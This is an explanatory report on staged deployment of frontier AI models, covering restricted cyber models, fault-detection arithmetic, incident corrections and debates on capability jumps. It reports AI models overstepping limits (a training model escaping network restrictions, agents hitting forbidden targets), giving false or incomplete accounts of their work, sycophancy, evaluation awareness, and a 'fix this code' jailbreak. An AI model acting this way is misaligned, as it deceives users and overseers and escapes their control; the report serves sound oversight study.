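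Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The evaluators can embarrass OpenAI with an unfavourable report, but OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

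Vetted partners use the model for real work, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public gets. In August 2026 OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced work, which includes attacking systems with their owners' permission. OpenAI tested both tiers on sensitive requests, such as building a chain of exploits (ways of using software flaws to break in). Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model available only to Red members, completed 95%, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

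A developer that removes safeguards for a customer has to know more about that customer. For the latest Red model, OpenAI added identity requirements, continuous monitoring for misbehaviour and a rule that customers can use the riskiest tools only from approved internet addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to use a published score to decide when to admit more partners.

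In a limited hosted release, some ordinary customers get the version that everyone else will soon have, with all its safeguards. This lets the developer see how the system performs under real demand and how often its filters block harmless work. Developers may also limit a release for reasons other than safety. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's limited first release would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity, because Astra was "a very large model".

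General hosted access brings in many more people, some of whom want to cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also uses separate filters and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. Investigators can link the activity of several accounts, which may reveal a plan that looks harmless in any one conversation. The commentary on the Preparedness Framework considers misuse of hosted models relatively low-stakes, since people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument applies to scams that grow over weeks, but not to an attack whose first use is catastrophic.

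Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it, and users can remove the model's refusals. Before publishing, the developer therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. Months of safe hosted use are weak evidence about that, because filters and monitoring may have prevented harm.

### Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity. In June 2026 it previewed the model to about 20 partners that the US government had approved. The partners had a head start of a few weeks before OpenAI opened the model to the public in July.

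OpenAI first had to establish how dangerous Astra was. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

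The company also tested whether Astra would break rules on its own initiative. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the break-in and added tempting but forbidden targets. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. Fried reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI had spent the 27 days between its first warning about Astra and the launch strengthening safeguards, but it left only days between the first customers and the general public. That is enough time to find a broken filter, but hardly enough to learn how a patient criminal would use the model. For the version most people use, the important stages therefore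 came before release, and OpenAI had to rely far more on its own tests than on lessons from users.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has had a slower rollout. Only selected customers in the Red tier received it at first, and the rest of the tier is due to get it over the coming weeks, according to The Indian Express. On the same day, OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to the whole Red tier.

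OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical as well. Its researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They reported the Firefox flaws to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which began releasing fixes. In a test without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted targets 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for its predecessor, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Violations fell from about one in 18 to about one in 1,400, so a model that runs many thousands of operations would still stray sometimes.

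Partners' tests also gave OpenAI useful information. The industrial security company Dragos tried the model in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective equipment. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards.

### What restriction costs defenders

People who protect computer systems need many of the same abilities as people who attack them. For example, a defender often has to build a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. A developer that limits a model to users it has vetted therefore also withholds it from many defenders.

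During the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's responders could not use leading models because of the models' safeguards. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that the Blue tier solves this problem. It may do so for examining malicious software or checking patches, but the 2.0% completion rate shows that it added little for the most sensitive work. Astra has the same limitation. In a test of breaking into business software remotely, Astra with Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them.

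OpenAI admits that restricting Astra will prevent some legitimate work by government agencies and businesses, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The filters may also mistakenly stop a long task unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task ends.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA cites. The objection is strongest when those models are nearly as good as the restricted one, because the limits then hinder defenders much more than attackers. It is weaker when the restricted model is far ahead. In OpenAI's Linux tests, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 flaws, while the older Sol exploited 166 with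 the same testing system. An attacker with a model like Sol would have missed most of the flaws GPT-6 Cyber could exploit, and defenders with early access could have started repairing them first.

The benefit lasts only if the repairs arrive before attackers get a comparable model. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but somebody still has to check each patch and the owners of the affected machines must install it. A small company without a security team may take months to install a patch and is also unlikely to be among Daybreak's vetted customers.

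## How a stage leads to a correction

Correcting a fault takes five steps. People use the model (exposure), someone notices the fault (detection), the developer works out its cause and severity (diagnosis), engineers try to fix it (repair), and they confirm that the fix worked and caused no new problem (check). A stage of deployment makes the next one safer only if all five happen.

Suppose a hosted model sometimes recommends two medicines that are dangerous together. Someone has to ask about those medicines, and that person or a pharmacist must recognise the answer as wrong and report it. The engineers then need to find out whether the model learned the mistake in training or took it from a bad website. They might add a filter within a day, but retraining might take weeks. After the fix, they should test whether the filter also blocks correct advice about either medicine.

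A developer can correct a problem without shutting the model down. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents to describe the options for hosted models, the only kind they considered. A developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, remove or filter one of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They advised developers to get customers to accept such measures in advance.

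### How much use it takes to find a fault

The rarer a fault is, the more people have to use the model before it shows up. If each use has the same small probability p of triggering the fault, and the uses are independent, then the probability that none of n uses triggers it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that the fault appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A trial of 10,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of triggering a fault that occurs once in a million uses. The developer needs about 3 million uses for a 95% chance.

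By the same formula, if nobody has seen the fault in n uses, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate the fault would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing. After 10,000 uses without the fault, that limit is about one in 3,300. If the public then uses the model 10 million times a day, a fault just under the limit would occur about 3,000 times a day.

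The volume of public use is a good argument for learning from deployment, since no laboratory can match it. OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 tasks on Astra would have had about a 5% chance of triggering a fault that occurs once in a million uses. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each used it just once a week, such a fault would occur about 500 times a week.

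But people may not notice a fault or report it. If they report only one occurrence in a hundred, the developer needs about 300 million uses, rather than 3 million, for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

The formula does not work when someone is deliberately looking for the fault. Perhaps only one ordinary request in a million happens to use wording that gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker who finds that wording can reuse it and share it, so nearly all of the attackers' requests could get through. Millions of harmless uses by ordinary customers are therefore poor evidence of what a determined criminal could do.

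More use doesn't help with hidden or delayed harm either. If a model writes code with a subtle security flaw, the programmer may be happy with it until someone exploits the flaw two years later. A model may also behave differently when people test it, so the rate in the trial may not match the rate in ordinary use. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising an evaluation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

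### When a trial is worth running

A trial that finds a fault is useful only if people act on the result. A two-period example shows how much this matters (economists have published more elaborate models of the same choice). At full use, a new technology brings a gain of 1 per period, but there is a 10% chance that it also causes harm of 15 per period, for a net result of −14. Nobody knows beforehand whether it is harmful. The expected value of one period of full use is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−14), or −0.5.

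A developer can release the technology to everyone at once or first run a trial with 10% of users. The trial makes the first period's gains and losses a tenth as large.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full use in both periods | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10% trial that reveals the truth, then full use only if safe | −0.05 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
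| 10% trial, then full use whatever it shows | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.55 |

The trial makes a technology worth deploying when it otherwise wouldn't be. Almost all of the benefit comes from being able to stop. If everyone ends up using the technology whatever the result, perhaps because a competitor releases it or the company has already promised it to customers, it would have been better not to deploy it at all.

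Real trials miss some harms, so suppose the trial catches a harmful technology with probability d and never raises a false alarm. The total value is then −0.55 + 1.4d, which is above zero only if d exceeds about 0.39. By the detection formula, reaching that probability takes about 500,000 uses if the harm shows up once in a million uses. With only 10,000 uses, d is about 0.01 and the total value is −0.54, hardly better than ignoring the result.

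The example also assumes that a small trial does little damage. That is reasonable for bad advice or buggy code, but not for a technology if one user could do as much damage with it as many. If a harmful technology did the full damage of 15 even in a 10% trial, the plan would be worth −0.5. The trial would still always reveal whether the technology was harmful, but people would find out only after the damage was done.

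### The correction must be faster than the next stage

The correction time has to be shorter than the stage. It includes the time until detection, which depends on how heavily people use the model. At 100,000 uses a day, a one-in-a-million fault first appears after ten days on average. If diagnosis, repair and checking take another five days, the correction time is 15 days, which fits within a month-long stage but not a week-long one. At 10 million uses a day, the fault appears within a few hours, and the correction time is slightly more than five days.

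With a wider release, people find faults sooner, but each fault does more harm while it is being repaired. If someone notices a fault the first time it occurs, the harm before detection is one occurrence at either level of use. During the five-day repair, the fault occurs another 0.5 times on average at the lower level and 50 times at the higher one. This is a reason to widen access slowly, even though a full release would be more informative.

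A developer can limit the damage by stopping first and working out the cause later, but people still have to decide to stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to have no internet access got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, which might have ended the run much sooner.

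### GPT-4o: a fault that the test users liked

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. By Sunday staff could tell that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about five to remove the update fully.

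That is fast, but OpenAI had already missed several chances to catch the fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before the launch. The model did well on prepared test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version so that the company can compare the results. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

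A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the company judged the model partly by its thumbs-up ratings, which users often give to flattery. The detection formula counts the uses that trigger a fault, but this fault made the results look better.

The diagnosis counts against the hope that user feedback will make models safer, because that feedback helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval also made the fault harder to see in the A/B test.

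Restoring the old version removed the faulty update but did not prevent another like it. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said behaviour such as deception would now be a reason to block a launch. Until then, the company had mostly used its evaluations of deception to track progress.

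The rollback is good evidence that a developer can quickly undo a visible fault in a hosted model if it still has a working older version, but weaker evidence that the harm was small. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Restoring the old version days later would not have reversed decisions people had already made with the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job.

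### Fable 5: a correction that many experts opposed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only selected security partners could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

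The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. They asked Fable 5 to review code with known flaws for security issues, and it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it produced repairs, and with some manual work the researchers turned these into scripts for testing them. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, took this description from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report.

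Moussouris argued that the request was not a jailbreak, because fixing bugs is the most useful thing an AI model can do for defenders. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported their main argument, that models such as Fable were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Security teams could get the same kind of code review from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or from Kimi 2.7, an open-weight Chinese model.

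Government officials gave two reasons for the export controls. The first was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that it had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused, Fortune (2026) reported. A senior official made a similar complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government did not consult other agencies before issuing the order, and an under secretary at the Commerce Department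 later told Congress that the law did not require it to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The experts have the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to gain from that result, and it had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, but the letter's signatories included people from Google and Nvidia. The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss. If three ordinary words got past the safeguards in one place, officials could reasonably wonder whether other wording would unlock the full abilities of Mythos. But nobody had publicly shown that it could, and Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal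 jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting shared criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. "Fix this code" gets a mixed score on these criteria. Almost anyone could have thought of it, but on the public evidence it gave attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere.

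The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, which seems to have been wrong, at least for this one technique. She also predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, and she seems to have been right about that.

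According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. The public knows the result of this outside check only through the company. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for its models and to tell it about malicious activity, and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some of the 18 days therefore went to negotiation, which makes them a poor measure of how long it takes to build a classifier.

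The Fable 5 suspension is strong evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone at short notice, even one that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is much less clear that the suspension prevented any harm, and defenders lost a useful tool while it lasted. The two-stage example left out the chance of wrongly stopping a safe technology. If the trial stops a safe technology with probability f, the total value falls by 0.9f. If f is 0.2, the trial has to catch a harmful technology with probability 0.52, rather than 0.39, to be worth running. Comparing the suspension with a wrongly stopped technology in this example is a little unfair to the government, since suspending a model for 18 days loses far less value than giving up a technology for good.

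### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model because of what it had found in internal tests. In some of them, the model went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first, or gave a false account of what it had done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

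OpenAI had promised this kind of decision after the GPT-4o rollback. In April 2025 it had launched an update despite its testers' doubts, but now it held back a flagship model because of how the model behaved. Outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier mistake led to the later caution. By September 2026 there had also been the break-in at Hugging Face and several other incidents, any of which would have been reason enough to be careful.

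Jain described the decision as a trade-off. Developers want a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, and Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this. But a model that is less likely to give up may also be less likely to stop and ask for permission. If so, engineers can't remove this fault the way they might remove a faulty reward signal, because the model would also lose some of the persistence that customers would pay for.

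Of these corrections, GPT-6.1 Astra's was the easiest on the public, because OpenAI found the faults without exposing any ordinary user to them. But it is stronger evidence for testing before release than for learning from release. It also doesn't show how reliable the tests are, because a bad model that they catch gets into the news, while a fault that they miss stays unknown until something goes wrong.

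OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The correction may have taken longer than 50 days, since the tests that exposed the faults came before the announcement.

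It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had fully corrected them. Infobae notes that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.2 Astra more often leaves out the obstacles it ran into when it reports on its work. In early tests it also resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the model refuses and said it was investigating the causes of the omissions. An incomplete report is a milder fault than a false one, but both give users a wrong idea of what the model has done. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra before the investigation was finished.

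## Whether capabilities jump between versions

A capability jump is a rise in ability much larger than the earlier trend predicted. Such a jump would contradict the premise that AGI comes in steps small enough to learn from. People disagree about how likely a jump is, partly because they measure ability in different ways.

### Measuring a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a survey of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

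AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans and the price of books. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them, and at least one of a century or more in 15. But old records are patchy, and a result can seem far above a trend because the trend is unclear. The group judged that only ten events had clearly produced a large jump, and that 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained one. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group picked trends it thought likely to jump. Neither of the two AI trends, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, contained a jump of ten years or more.

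*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces some of the ten events to thresholds. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, which put it more than a century ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually for 16 years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, beat the trend by about 500 years for a similar reason. Grace points out that someone who followed the separate trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump.

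Other jumps were harder to foresee. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They relied on newly discovered physics and on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By contrast, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea, and it never filled its holds.

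The size of a jump also depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth was accelerating, as it was for British warships. The same problem arises with AI, whose progress has also been speeding up.

Jumps were most common in features of a product that weren't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

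### Is AGI a special case?

History suggests that any particular jump is unlikely, but AGI may be an unusual technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons for thinking that it is and finds none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

One argument is that a developer that has trained one AGI can run many copies at little extra cost, so the world's total intelligence might jump. AI Impacts replies that people can copy any software this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines without causing a jump, because it replaces one that was nearly as good. Copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

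Another argument for jumps is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so ability would leap when someone found it. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. Language models are some evidence against a single missing idea, since they have improved for years through more computing power and many changes in training. LeCun, who expects AGI to need a different kind of machine, would say that the idea is still missing.

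Capabilities could also jump because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a machine gains the last skill it needs to replace a person, its other skills may be far above human level. For instance, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for the roads, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so that cycling suddenly becomes safer. AI Impacts replies that people can usually benefit from a machine's strengths earlier by working with it, as drivers already do with computer navigation. It admits that this fails for some strengths, such as speed, because a human driver can't steer at a computer's pace. This exception is important for AI agents, because a hacker who has to check every step of an AI's attack slows it to human speed, and the attack gets much faster once the AI no longer needs checking.

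If AI speeds up its own development, the feedback loop is not strictly a jump, but it could look like one from outside. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. This objection was stronger before AI models began contributing to research on their successors, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. It still partly holds, because such contributions do not show that the loop will run quickly.

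In these replies, AI Impacts relied on an "extremely low" base rate of jumps. At the time, it had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the larger survey, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. This makes the replies somewhat weaker than they first seemed.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute about jumps in capabilities is between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises it.

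Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff speeds* predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year, and doubling in four years would require 19% a year. Christiano calls this scenario a slow takeoff, but AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries and "fast" for one that lasts minutes to days.

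Christiano argues that anyone who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse version slightly earlier, and that the worse version would still have been very useful. Companies can sell the worse version, so they have good reason to build it. If a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will make the change as soon as possible, so easy improvements don't accumulate until one company makes them all at once. On this view, AI will have transformed the economy before it becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, and people will have had time to test the weaker systems.

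Yudkowsky replies that a curve can be smooth without giving people much warning. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Yudkowsky also doubts that the intermediate versions will have much effect on the economy, because regulators may keep them out of use for years. An AI that wanted to harm people might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed.

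His more fundamental objection is that some inventions have no slightly worse version that is still useful. He compares AI to a nuclear bomb, where a tiny difference in design can decide whether the chain reaction dies out or the bomb explodes. In a reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons, if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, there are probably none left after 10,000 generations. If each releases 1.001, there are about 22 million. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold. As long as each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, progress dies out, but above that threshold it sustains itself and grows. Christiano answers that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. That is probably true, but the interval between them could be very short.

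Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. The number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano thinks this happened because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He argues that progress is gradual in whatever a process is optimising and can be extremely rapid in everything else. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to grow gradually.

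I find this reply convincing for abilities that developers work on and customers pay for.

 

Christiano's argument is much less reassuring about dangerous abilities that nobody set out to build, since he says those can change very fast. AI Impacts' finding that sudden jumps are more common in a technology's side features than in its main purpose supports this. Training a model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into software, even if the developer neither aimed for that ability nor tracked it.

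The two men also disagree less than their examples suggest. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three. In *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a commenter raised their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but put almost all of it on futures close to the boundary between slow and fast. Two people can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be fast and still expect nearly the same thing to happen.

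Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one near-term event to disagree about, which was whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. In the summer of 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

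If an event happens that one forecaster gave a 16% chance and another gave 8%, the first forecaster's view becomes twice as credible relative to the second's. Had no AI reached gold, Christiano's view would have gained credibility by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). But both forecasters thought gold unlikely, and Christiano admitted that neither had studied the question carefully. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. The medals are modest evidence that progress was faster than Christiano expected, and hardly any evidence of a jump.

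### How steady gains can look sudden

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit additions right, while larger ones did much better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the sharp rise came largely from the scoring. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives no credit for two correct digits out of three. When they measured how close the answers were to correct, the same family of models improved smoothly with size.

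Tasks with many steps produce the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has a cyber range (a mock computer network for practising attacks) where a complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, the probability of completing the attack is p^32.

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
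| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |

The average number of steps completed rises by about 7 and then by 8, which looks like steady progress. But full attacks go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more often than not. The change can look even more abrupt if testers run only ten attempts. With a 0.90 chance of success per step, they have about a 70% chance of seeing no complete attack, while at 0.98 they would expect to see five.

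In real attacks, though, a model can often retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others. If one hard step stops every attempt, the completion rate will stay at zero while the model improves at everything else, then rise steeply once the model can get past that step. Aeroplanes similarly took the Atlantic record once they had enough range.

A sudden rise can still be harmful under Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, because the owner of a network cares whether an intruder gets all the way in, and the all-or-nothing score measures that. But their work suggests that a developer can get a warning by recording how many steps each version completes, since that number can show the danger approaching while the rate of full completion is still close to zero.

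### The record from 2024 to 2026

More recent work has focused on how fast the best models improve. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 points a year since, although the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

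OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, is a natural candidate for a jump because it was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It raised the best score by 5.9 points, which equals about five months of progress at the later rate or about nine months at the earlier one. By AI Impacts' method, which also subtracts the time since the previous record, the jump was smaller still.

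AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years of progress, which would be 150 points on this index at the current rate. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, about 28 points separate GPT-4 from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out more than two and a half years later. No AI model has come anywhere near a ten-year jump on the index. But ten years is far too high a threshold for judging staged deployment, because a developer that needs five months to find and repair a fault could be in trouble after a jump of one year.

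Most steps are smaller than o1-preview's. The lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically stays on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At 15 points a year, the typical step is about 2 points, which is too small for the index to measure with much confidence. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than even the o1-preview step.

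The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any single jump. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Two separate straight lines, the later one steeper, fitted those three best, and reasoning models seemed to be causing the change. Grace had earlier found 15 trends in older technologies whose growth rate changed sharply, and 14 of them had a jump at the same time as such a change. She warned that this was only a quick observation, but it suggests that a developer who sees a jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards.

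The index has stayed close to its new trend line. In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a gain of about 16 points a year.

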